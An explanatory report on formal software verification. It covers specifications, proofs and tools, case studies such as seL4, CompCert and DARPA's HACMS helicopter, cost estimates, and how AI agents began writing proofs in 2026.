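# Formal software verification for critical software and for the systems around AI

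## What a proof about software establishes

Formal software verification means proving, in a logic that a machine can check, that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a report by a US expert committee of the National Academies, traces the idea to Robert Floyd's 1967 deductive method for flowcharts and Tony Hoare's 1969 method for structured programs. Engineers have since proved the correctness of an operating system kernel (the core that controls the rest of a computer's software), a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols. These proofs took so much skilled labour that most software was never verified. Verification has become more urgent because AI systems now find and exploit bugs quickly. AI systems can also write proofs, which reduces the labour required.

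A program is a set of instructions that a computer follows to turn inputs into outputs. A specification is a precise logical statement of what the program must or must not do, usually without saying how. A proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, ending in the statement that the program meets the specification. A proof checker is a small piece of software that accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules, so it matters little who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does little harm if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI can try again.

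### Tests and proofs

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A fuzz test runs it on a very large number of generated inputs and looks for crashes. Both leave most inputs untried. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second a computer would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Testers therefore pick inputs that exercise every line or every branch of the code and hope that the program behaves the same way on the rest. Often it doesn't. The National Academies cite studies in which deployed software failed in code that the tests had exercised, but not in a way that exposed the defect.

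A proof covers every input that the specification covers, but many specifications have a precondition that limits those inputs. For example, a search routine may require a sorted list, and a proof about the routine then does not cover unsorted lists.

### A sorting function, specified badly and then well

Suppose a company orders a function that sorts lists of whole numbers. The specification requires only that, for every input list, the output is in order, meaning that no element is larger than the one after it. The contractor delivers a function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. This function meets the specification because an empty list has no two elements out of order. A proof checker will correctly accept a proof of this.

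*Week 9*, a chapter of course notes on the proof assistant Lean, gives the repair. The output must also be a permutation of the input: it must contain the same elements, each the same number of times. A function f then sorts correctly if

> for every list l: sorted(f(l)) and permutation(f(l), l)

The function that always returns the empty list now fails on every non-empty list, such as [3, 1]. The permutation condition is not enough by itself either, because a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. The phrase about the number of times is also necessary, because without it a function that returns [1, 3] for [3, 1, 3] would pass. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), which uses the same two-part specification, explains permutation more simply by saying that whatever occurs in one list occurs in the other, but it restricts that explanation to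 lists without repeated elements.

Insertion sort meets the full specification. *Insertion Sort, Correctly* (2024), a blog post on the subject, likens it to the way many people sort a hand of cards: take one card at a time and put it in its place among those already in order. Writing h :: t for a list with first element h and remainder t, the program is

```
insert(x, [])     = [x]
insert(x, h :: t) = x :: h :: t         if x ≤ h
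                  = h :: insert(x, t)   otherwise

sort([])          = []
sort(h :: t)      = insert(h, sort(t))
```

The proof uses induction, which lets a finite argument cover infinitely many inputs. Every list is either empty or an element followed by a shorter list. So a statement is true of all lists if it is true of the empty list and if, whenever it is true of a list t, it is also true of t with any one element added to the front.

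Each line of the definition of *insert* keeps x and every old element, so insert(x, l) contains exactly x and the elements of l. If l is in order, insert(x, l) is too. When l is empty, the result is [x], which is in order. When x ≤ h, x goes to the front, and nothing behind it is smaller because h was the smallest element of l. Otherwise h stays in front, followed by insert(x, t). The list t is shorter than l, so insert(x, t) is in order by the induction hypothesis, and it remains to show that h is no larger than any of its elements. These are x, which is larger than h in this case, and the elements of t, which are no smaller than h because l was in order.

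The proof for *sort* is by induction on the input list. Sorting the empty list gives the empty list, which satisfies both conditions. For h :: t, we assume that sort(t) is in order and has the elements of t. Then insert(h, sort(t)) is in order and contains h and the elements of t, which are the elements of the input.

The argument holds for lists of any length and numbers of any size. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter that divides the proof into the same four lemmas, notes that the proof does not cover efficiency. The running time of insertion sort grows with the square of the list's length, so a program proved correct would still be too slow for a customer with a billion records to use.

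### Three families of tools

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or ACL2, the user writes the definitions, the theorem and the steps of the proof, much as above but in a formal language. Most users write short commands, called tactics ("do induction on the list", "simplify"), from which the assistant builds the full proof for its checker. These systems can express almost any mathematical statement, but proofs in them take a lot of work. When a proof fails, the user faces a leftover goal, a statement that still needs proof. LiteratePrograms' *Insertion sort (ACL2)* gives an example for the theorem above. ACL2, which searches for much of the proof automatically, stops at a goal that amounts to the obvious fact that an element inserted into a list is in the resulting list. The user states this as a separate lemma, ACL2 proves it by induction, and the next attempt gets further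 before it stops at another goal. A leftover goal can also be false, in which case the program or the specification is wrong. The user usually has to work out whether a goal is false or just needs a lemma.

Other verifiers, including Dafny, Verus and SPARK, rely on an automated solver, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample by itself. Most of these are SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which combine logical search with built-in rules for subjects such as arithmetic and arrays. The programmer annotates the code with preconditions, postconditions and, for each loop, an invariant, which is a fact that stays true on every pass. The verifier turns the code and annotations into logical formulas, and if the solver can prove them unaided, the programmer writes no proof at all. Otherwise, as Christakis, Leino and colleagues describe, the result may be a genuine error,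 a spurious warning or a timeout, and the main difficulty is telling whether a reported problem is genuine. For example, Dafny's documentation describes a case in which Dafny could not prove that setting the last binary digit of a 32-bit number to zero never makes the number larger, when the statement mixed two ways of representing the number. The usual remedy is for the programmer to assert an intermediate fact that the solver can prove and from which it can prove the original statement. A proof that used to work may also fail after a small edit, because the solver's search depends on arbitrary details such as the names and order of definitions.

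Model checkers for designs work on a formal model, a mathematical description of a program or machine, rather than on code. Lamport created the design language TLA+, and his *A High-Level View of TLA+* builds such a model from a condition on the possible starting states and a relation that fixes which steps may lead from one state to the next. The model checker then generates every state that those steps can reach and tests a property in each, for instance that two servers never hold the same lock. TLC, the checker that Yu, Manolios and Lamport introduced in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, needs a finite version of the design. The engineer might fix three servers and two messages, and a clean result then shows only that the property holds for that configuration. A failure is comparatively easy to read because it comes as a trace, a step-by-step route from a starting state to the violation.

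Traces are well suited to race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when processes act in a particular order. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) uses a trace to reconstruct the defect that triggered the long outage of Amazon's Northern Virginia cloud region in October 2025. But programmers can still implement a sound design incorrectly, and Lamport says that a high-level model "doesn't prevent coding errors". Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) therefore combine methods. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai report that AWS uses model checking for the design of storage and database services, and proofs about the implementation for critical security boundaries, such as the code that controls access.

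### From memory safety to secrecy

The word "verified" means little unless the reader knows which property was proved. The least demanding property in common use is memory safety, which means that the program never reads or writes memory it should not. Proving it is still valuable because it rules out bugs like the one that helped the Internet Worm spread in 1988, in which a program wrote past the end of the space reserved for its input. Attackers have used bugs of this type ever since.

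The next property, absence of crashes, adds that the program never divides by zero, never computes a number too large for its storage, and so on. *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide from AdaCore, the company behind the SPARK tools, describes five levels of assurance, from Stone to Platinum. The Silver level covers memory safety and absence of run-time errors, except running out of memory. The function that always returns an empty list would easily reach this level. AdaCore recommends Silver as the default for critical software.

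Functional correctness means that the program does what its full specification requires. It corresponds to AdaCore's Platinum level, which the guide calls seldom applicable because of the cost. The level below, Gold, means proof of a few key properties. A functional correctness proof for real code also establishes the weaker properties. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists errors that the functional correctness proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, also rules out: buffer overflows, null pointer errors, memory leaks and arithmetic exceptions. The proof covers these errors because its formal model represents C programs in enough detail to include them. The sorting proof above doesn't model memory addresses, so it implies nothing about how a C version would handle memory.

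Information-flow properties concern who can learn or alter what. *seL4 enforces integrity* defines confidentiality as the rule that nobody reads information without the authority to read it, and integrity as the same rule for writing. One exact definition of confidentiality is that an outsider must observe the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the secret. Functional correctness does not guarantee this, because the specification may require the program to reveal the secret. For example, if a password checker's specification requires it to report how many leading characters of a guess are right, a correct implementation lets an attacker recover the password one character at a time.

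Secrecy is at the top of this order more for practical reasons than logical ones. A program can keep secrets without being correct, for example by producing no output. But the secrecy proof for a useful program generally builds on a correctness proof. In 2009, Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, had proved only that the kernel's C code matched its specification. The group later showed that the specification implies strong security properties, which therefore also hold for the code.

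### The trusted base and the two gaps

Every proof about software depends on a trusted base, the unproved things that must be right for the proof to hold for the real system. These are the specification, the formal model, the proof checker, the compiler that translates the code into machine instructions, and the hardware.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is an unusually frank inventory of one. On ARM processors the proof takes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code to be correct. It starts from a kernel already loaded and in a proper initial state, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. It assumes that the hardware behaves as the formal model describes, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory directly, as some network cards and disk controllers could. The compiler has dropped off the list for some processors, where an automatic tool proves that the machine code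 matches the C code. The logic and the proof assistant remain on it. Proof tools do sometimes have soundness bugs, flaws that let them accept a false statement, but seL4's developers consider the assumptions about assembly and hardware much more likely to cause problems.

Most of that inventory concerns the gap between the formal model and the running code. A proof is about a mathematical object, and the running system may differ from it. The National Academies describe several ways to narrow the gap. Engineers can generate the code from the formal model, extract a formal model from the code and prove that it captures all the code's behaviour, or develop the two together under rules that keep them matched. Even then, the proof doesn't cover anything the model omits. The standard example is time. An implementation of RSA encryption may compute correct results but reveal the key through how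 long it takes. Leaks through timing, power use or other physical effects are called side channels, and the confidentiality proof of seL4 expressly excludes timing channels.

The other gap is between specification and intent. The sorting specification had this gap, and the National Academies describe a more alarming example, a service specified to take a line of input, parse it and execute it. One can prove that the service does this for every input, but such a service lets any stranger run commands on the machine. A related failure is the vacuous proof, which is valid but establishes nothing, for instance because its precondition can never hold. For example, every function "correctly sorts all lists that are both empty and ten elements long", because no such list exists.

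No tool closes this gap, because the behaviour people want starts as an informal idea in their heads. Software Foundations quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." People can still look for mismatches. The developers of seL4 test code they have already verified, partly to confirm that the specification describes the behaviour they wanted. These tests are worthwhile because specifications of real systems have turned out to be wrong.

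### Why the halting problem is not an obstacle

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Readers who have studied some computer science often object that software verification is therefore impossible, but these results rule out only a procedure that works for every program, not proofs about particular programs.

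Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly determines, for every program, whether it stops. People can still prove that a particular program stops. Insertion sort does, because each call of *sort* or *insert* works on a shorter list than the call before. Other programs are much harder to verify. For example, a program could search for an odd perfect number and stop when it finds one, and proving that it stops would settle an open question in number theory. An engineer who controls the design of a flight computer has no reason to include such a program.

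Verification tools restrict what programmers may write, which is less convenient but makes it possible to prove things about the resulting programs. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* notes that Rocq requires every function to be total, meaning it must return a result for every input. Rocq rejects definitions that have no evident reason to terminate. SPARK limits the use of pointers and parallel tasks because, according to AdaCore, full support for them would make its kind of proof infeasible.

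Because of undecidability, an automated solver will fail on some true statements, however good it becomes, and a person or an AI must then supply the missing steps. This takes the most work for existing code, whose programmers never had to write down why their loops end or which pointers may refer to the same memory. The National Academies observe that formal methods work best on software "designed with proofs in mind" and are hard to apply to legacy code, which is most of the code now in use.

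## What earlier verified systems proved, cost and withstood

Before AI systems could write useful proofs, a few teams of specialists verified real software by hand, nearly always software they had designed to be verified. The best evidence on how worthwhile verification is comes from what those proofs cost and how the code has fared since.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to a minimum. It keeps programs apart and lets them communicate only through channels that the system's designer has allowed. File systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Its developers, at the Australian research institute NICTA, started with the kernel because a single bug there can damage everything else on the machine.

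Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe their method in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014). They wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language close to mathematics, and a tool translated it into the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle. They also wrote a more abstract specification and a fast C version by hand. They proved that the translated prototype does only what the abstract specification allows and that the C code does only what the prototype allows, so the C code also conforms to the abstract specification. Most of the work on the prototype went into invariants that every kernel operation must preserve, such as the rule that a reference always leads to an object of the expected type.

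Published sizes for seL4 differ because sources count different parts of the code. In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, which together make the 9,300 that some sources quote. Trustworthy Systems counted only 7,500 lines as verified, leaving out the assembly and start-up code. The proof came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 3,500 printed pages.

The figures for effort differ even more. Klein and colleagues give this breakdown:

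| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the C code meets the specification | 11 |
| Proof of an optimised route for messages between programs | 0.4 |
| Proofs of integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Proof that the machine code matches the C code | 2 |
| Formal description of access rights, tied to the specification | 2 |

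The commonly cited figure of 20 person-years covers the tools, the specifications and the C proof. Adding the proofs about messages, security and machine code brings the total to 27. Trustworthy Systems' older figure of 25 included design, documentation and programming. A person-year is one person's work for a year. A team finished the proof in July 2009 after about five years, so press reports that it took 20 years are wrong.

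Klein and colleagues put the cost at $362 per line of code, counting the kernel, the tools and the C proof. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives nearly the same price alongside 12 person-years of work, but the original calculation used 22.7. By the industry's rule of thumb, certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, costs $1,000 a line and requires less proof. The 2009 paper by Klein's team gave that figure as $10,000, which they later called an embarrassing typo. They forecast that a similar new kernel would take 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. This forecast predates AI agents. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that developers using AI agents verified a small teaching kernel in 102 days.

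Student projects and a port to Intel processors had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest, and verification revealed another 144. Most were typos, misread specifications or incomplete updates, but many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. In one place the code tested for zero to detect that no interrupt was waiting, although the ARM hardware signals this with 255. Comparing the two counts somewhat overstates the benefit of verification, since the C code was new and few people had used it.

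Every change to verified code means rechecking the proof and often repairing it. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to write and about a week to verify. The worst case was a new kind of single-use permission to answer a message. It changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke invariants throughout the kernel.

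seL4's developers report no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009. They have found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, and small ones in every kind of code or assumption that the proofs leave out. Zupancic (2024) explained two of these to a worried user on the project's mailing list. On some ARM processors, a program could halt the kernel by asking it to discard cached data for memory that the program could only read. The hardware forbade this and the kernel did not. The other bug, in an unverified multicore version, made the kernel follow a null pointer. Normally this would also just halt the machine, and Zupancic thought a takeover possible but very unlikely.

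The developers keep this record themselves, so it should be read with some caution. But the code is open source, and outsiders have had years to look for a counterexample. The defects were also found where one would expect them if the proofs were sound.

The seL4 kernel guarantees isolation. A web server with a bug is no harder to break into on seL4 than elsewhere, but the intruder then controls only the server and whatever it has permission to reach. If the system's designer granted the server too many permissions, the kernel will let the intruder use them.

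Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the proofs have grown to well over a million lines but still cover seL4 only on a single processor core, and that a version for mixed real-time workloads is due to be verified in 2027. The electric car maker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024, and it also runs in national security systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with it for ten years, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). These uses are still niches, and Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because users must supply almost everything an operating system normally provides. Most successful deployments have involved its creators or several graduates of their university. Ready-made systems built on seL4 are now starting to reduce that dependence.

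### The CompCert compiler

A compiler can introduce a bug into a correct program while translating it. CompCert, a C compiler developed in France by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source prescribes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) divides CompCert's 42,000 lines of Coq (the proof assistant now called Rocq) into 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 for the definitions of the languages involved and 32,000 for the proof. That is about five lines of proof per line of compiler, while seL4 has 23 per line of code. The ratios are hard to compare, though, because CompCert's developers wrote most of the compiler in the proof assistant's own compact language. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the effort as 6 person-years.

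CompCert has had an unusually good independent test. Researchers built Csmith, a program that generates random C programs to expose compiler errors. By early 2011 they had found wrong output code from every compiler they tested except the development version of CompCert, on which they had spent about six years of processor time. They emphasized that they had found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, though they had found some there in all the other compilers. Random testing can miss errors, but it had found them in every other compiler tested.

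CompCert's proof removes only one source of security vulnerabilities, which is miscompilation. For example, if a C program writes past the end of a buffer, CompCert does not repair it.

Few programmers use CompCert outside safety-critical work, partly because the code it produces is slower. Its developers have not verified some of the aggressive optimisations that other compilers perform. Yet *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites a 12% improvement in the worst-case running time of some Airbus software with CompCert. This is possible because makers of flight software often switch optimisations off so that inspectors can match the machine code to the source, and CompCert's code can be faster than unoptimised code.

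### The HACMS helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, arranged the best-known test of verified software against deliberate attack. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) worked on four vehicles, including a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The aircraft part was an $18 million project that ran for four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

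Before the developers changed anything, a red team (attackers working for the programme) spent a month trying to break into each vehicle, which provided a baseline that security demonstrations often lack. AFCEA, a defence electronics association, reports that the team took over all four. On the helicopter, they reached the flight controls from the main computer system.

Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the developers rebuilt only the security-critical code with formal methods and confined the rest to "legacy" partitions, which seL4 kept separate. They proved memory safety and protection against malformed or unauthenticated messages. They also proved that the vehicle would act on authenticated messages it received, because a helicopter could be secure but unusable if it ignored all commands.

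DARPA then gave the red team six weeks with the modified helicopter, and they failed to get in. For the next round, DARPA let them start inside the partition that ran the camera, with root access (full administrative control of that partition), according to AcaWiki's *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* reports that they still could not take over the flight controls. In February 2017, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the helicopter in mid-flight. Some subsystems were compromised, but the aircraft kept flying safely, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019).

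DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021 and invited the audience to attack it, but nobody succeeded. *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a demonstration in which attackers entered the ordinary version through its camera, overwrote the keys that protected the radio link and flew the craft away.

Starting the attackers inside the camera partition made this a stronger test than an ordinary break-in attempt, because it showed whether attackers who already controlled one part of the software could reach the rest. But it showed only what particular people could do in a limited time. A hostile state could spend years on the same aircraft. It could also jam the radio or tamper with the chips, which no proof about the software prevents.

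The exercise also cannot separate the effect of the proofs from that of the redesign, because splitting a system into isolated parts helps even without proofs. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, cites a study in which the seL4 group estimated that a microkernel design would eliminate 29% of critical Linux vulnerabilities and make another 55% less than critical. The argument for the proofs is that this isolation depends on the kernel enforcing it correctly.

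Some of the tools have since moved into the armed services. In April 2025, DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* still said that "broad adoption is needed".

### Everest: HACL* and miTLS

Project Everest, a collaboration that included Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria, set out to build verified versions of the software that protects web traffic. Two of its main components are HACL*, a library of cryptographic routines, and miTLS, an implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections between browsers and websites. The proofs for HACL* cover memory safety, functional correctness, and the absence of any influence by secrets on which instructions run or which memory addresses the code uses. This last property prevents the most common timing leaks. The proofs cannot show that the underlying ciphers are hard to break, so that remains an assumption.

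Developers worked on miTLS for about ten years, but most applications kept using OpenSSL, which is not formally verified. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives one reason: miTLS offers programmers a different set of functions, so anyone switching from OpenSSL would have to rewrite the part of their application that calls it. HACL* was easier to adopt one routine at a time, because a cryptographic routine has a small, fixed interface. It still met objections at Firefox, because a tool generates the library's C code, and correct generated code may not follow an organisation's conventions for naming, comments and layout. Those conventions matter because Firefox's engineers have to read and maintain the code they ship.

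Verification can also help people who never install verified code. Formal analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3 helped uncover an attack that let an adversary impersonate a client. Correcting a draft standard protects users of every library that later implements it.

### Amazon: TLA+ and Cedar

Amazon's engineers got results with much less work by model checking their designs in TLA+, which doesn't require anyone to write a proof. Bernardi and colleagues quote the engineers' account of a bug in the database DynamoDB that "passed unnoticed through extensive design reviews, code reviews, and testing". The engineers also found that checking a design gave them the confidence to try optimisations they would otherwise have thought too risky. This evidence comes from satisfied users rather than a controlled comparison, and it concerns reliability more than resistance to attack.

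Amazon developed Cedar, a language for access rules, and uses it in its commercial authorisation services. A customer writes policies in it, such as "managers may read these files", and Cedar decides whether to allow each request. Its developers wrote a formal model in Lean and proved, for instance, that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. The production code is a separate program in Rust. The developers check that it matches the model by running both on large numbers of generated inputs and comparing the answers, which is testing rather than proof.

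### Why adoption stayed narrow

Kleppmann gives an economic explanation. For most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving there are none, and users bear much of the cost of bugs instead of the developer. At seL4's cost, verification makes economic sense for almost nothing except small components that many other systems depend on.

Price alone does not explain the limited adoption, however, since miTLS was free. Its potential users would have had to pay for the switch and then maintain code whose proofs few of them could read. Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of Kry10, a company that sells an operating system based on seL4, argues in the seL4 Foundation's conference programme that the remaining obstacles are "largely self-inflicted". He says the field promised too much, built tools that are painful to use, and kept to research when customers needed support.

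Regulation has not helped much either. Authorities hesitate to require formal verification while the technology is immature, so suppliers hesitate to invest in it. June Andronick, one of seL4's original verifiers, found that a draft European standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. The maker of a verified kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, for example by running a tool that looks for memory errors the proof had already ruled out. The drafters have accepted Andronick's proposals to add proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, though the standard is not yet final.

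## Choosing what to verify

CompCert, seL4 and miTLS all have strong proofs and relatively few users. A team can reduce the risk of the same outcome by asking five questions about a piece of code before anyone writes a specification for it:

1. How many systems depend on it?
2. Can attackers reach it?
3. Is its correct behaviour clear?
4. How large is it, and how often does it change?
5. Will anyone deploy the verified version?

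Dependence and exposure come first because they are quick to judge and rule out most software. Funders use similar criteria. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) asks for components that protect many other systems or that sit where untrusted data enters a trusted system. Applicants must also state a meaningful security specification and show a credible route to deployment.

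### Dependence, exposure and clarity

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests five open-source candidates for verification that many systems depend on. The Linux kernel and many devices use zlib to compress data. Billions of devices contain libcurl, which transfers files over the internet. Smartphones and web browsers store data in SQLite, a small database. KVM and Firecracker let one physical computer run several virtual machines that are supposed to stay isolated from each other. Large cloud providers rely on KVM, which is part of Linux, and AWS uses Firecracker for its Lambda service. A flaw in such software can let one cloud customer read another's data.

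Code is exposed if an attacker can choose its input. An SSH server, through which administrators log in to a machine remotely, is an extreme case because it must process data from strangers before authenticating them. ARIA cites regreSSHion, a 2024 bug, as an example of how one error there can give attackers full control of a very large number of machines. But verification won't help much if attackers have an easier way in. ARIA estimates that 60–70% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that rely on phishing, other manipulation of people or a compromised supplier.

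Correct behaviour is clearest when someone has already written it down. Published standards describe SSH and TLS in detail, but nobody has a comparable account of everything a web browser should do. Compression has a short requirement, that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how the team that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to translate zlib into Lean and prove that the translation meets this requirement. The requirement is incomplete, because a program that copies its input unchanged also meets it. A full specification would have to include the compressed format that other programs expect.

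An experiment by Anthropic shows how much finding bugs can depend on knowing the rules that code should obey. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 code containing 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of such rules. Claude's informal correctness proofs exposed eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rules from the code, and it found all 21 when the researchers supplied them. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues had already called specification "the new bottleneck" in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012), after working on a microkernel other than seL4.

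A proof about code also needs an exact definition of what each instruction in the programming language does. COBOL, which banks and governments still use widely, has no such definition for most of its many dialects. Researchers who attempted one in the 1990s said it covered only 40% of the language.

### Size, change and the published cost estimate

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also gives a formula for the cost of a proof. It takes seL4 as the reference, rounded to 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, and assumes that effort grows with the square of code size:

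> person-years = 20 × (lines of code / 10,000)² / AI speed-up

Firecracker has 50,000 lines, five times as many as the reference. Five squared is 25, so the proof would take 25 × 20 = 500 person-years by hand, or 50 if AI makes the work ten times faster. SQLite has 156,000 lines, 15.6 times as many as the reference, so its proof would take about 4,900 person-years by hand, or 490 with the same AI speed-up. SQLite is about three times as large as Firecracker and would take nearly ten times as much work.

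| Candidate | Lines of code | Person-years by hand | With a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 50,000 | 500 | 50 |
| zlib | 55,000 | 600 | 60 |
| libcurl | 149,000 | 4,400 | 440 |
| KVM | 150,000 | 4,500 | 450 |
| SQLite | 156,000 | 4,900 | 490 |

Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times the reference, so the formula gives 320 million person-years to verify it by hand. A 2008 estimate for writing the Linux kernel was 7,500 person-years, which the essay uses as the upper limit for a major, sustained project. To verify Linux within that limit, AI would have to make the work about 43,000 times faster. The essay's forecast was a speed-up of three to ten times over the next few years. Because effort grows with the square of code size, a hundredfold speed-up would let a team verify only ten times as much code for the same effort.

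The formula assumes that code doesn't change, but developers keep adding code and must specify that too. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026) followed several projects from one recorded change to the next and found that some developers had to write new specifications just to keep coverage steady. According to Alastair Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), AWS engineers reported that proofs about their authorisation engine became more brittle as the code grew, and that the proofs eventually delayed deployments. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that constant change would be the "death knell for verification". Donaldson thinks this argument will be much weaker if AI systems can repair proofs automatically. Until a team has seen AI do this on its own code, it should prefer to verify code that changes slowly.

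### Where the square law comes from

The square law combines three findings, most of them from seL4. In 2013, Trustworthy Systems found that the length of a formal specification rises with the length of the code. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues examined 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large developments, and found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves (*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, 2015). *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, cites a 2014 study of seL4 in which effort rose in direct proportion to proof length. So if code doubles in size, its specification doubles, and its proof becomes four times as long and takes four times as much effort.

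Matichuk and colleagues measured individual lemmas, and applying their result to whole programs is a weak step in this reasoning. It is reasonable if the statements to be proved grow with the program, as they might in a kernel where every operation must preserve the same invariants. But the formula overestimates the effort if engineers can divide the program into parts and verify each separately. It gives 2,000 person-years for a program of 100,000 lines, but only 200 in total for ten independent parts of 10,000 lines each.

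Such a division does seem to work for simple properties. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) describes function-by-function proofs of memory safety for embedded operating systems. The median proof took 72 minutes to develop. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025) reports using AI to prove theorems about ordinary business software, at an average verification cost of $2.19 per API (a function that other programs can call). The share of theorems that the AI proved was no lower for larger projects.

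Lines of code are also a crude measure of difficulty. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), the same one-line fix took 3.5 seconds of computer time to verify against a specification that described only the object being changed. It took 19.9 seconds when the specification also described the permission to use the object and the two ways the code could exit. A person writing the longer specification also has more to get right.

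The formula is based on a single project, seL4, and its estimates depend heavily on which lines are counted. CompCert took 6 person-years. The essay lists it at 46,000 lines, for which the formula would give about 420 person-years, but most of those lines appear to be proof. The compiler itself has about 6,000 lines, for which the formula gives 7 person-years. That is a good match, but CompCert's compiler is too close to seL4 in size to show whether the square law holds for much larger programs. The formula also leaves out the effort of writing the specification.

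### What the 2026 runs changed

In 2026, AI agents produced proofs on a scale that would have been impractical by the formula's estimate. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports on a joint project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved that 239 entry points (library functions that other programs call) in 123 open-source libraries do not crash under stated conditions. If those libraries averaged just 10,000 lines each, full proofs by hand would take about 2,500 person-years according to the formula.

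But Claude did not produce full proofs. A proof that a library does not crash does not rule out logic bugs, which are common. While looking for 21 known logic bugs, Anthropic's researchers came across 316 others in older versions of SQLite and three compression and image libraries. So the run does not refute the formula, which was about something much harder to prove.

Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal is a better test because its agents proved stronger properties. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean. seL4's verifiers wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that rate 6.5 million lines would take 650 person-years. The Signal project lasted four weeks, so even a team of fifty would have spent about four person-years on it.

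That comparison exaggerates the speed-up if the agents' proofs are longer than necessary. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that the work covered only parts of the protocol, that it benefited from earlier verification by the Signal Foundation, and that its cost was not disclosed. Still, an estimate of a tenfold speed-up in writing proofs now looks too low.

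Now that agents can write proofs, the length of a proof no longer determines how much human labour it takes. Proofs may still grow with the square of the statement's size, but if so, the extra work takes computing time. The formula is therefore still useful for ranking candidates, and as a warning that proving full functional correctness takes disproportionately more work for a large, tightly connected program than for a small one. It no longer predicts person-years or how long a project will take, and it never applied to simple properties that engineers can prove one function at a time. ARIA's budgets reflect this change. It expects teams of two to four people, with each team spending up to £200,000 on computing in every eight-week cycle.

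People still have to decide what the code should do and check that the specification matches. So when a team with capable agents compares two candidates for verification, how clear the intended behavior is matters more than how much code there is.

### A library, a component or a design

Verifying a whole library is simplest for its users, who don't have to remember which functions the proof covers, but it takes the most work. By the formula, a component with a tenth of SQLite's code would take a hundredth as much work to verify, or about five person-years with a tenfold speed-up.

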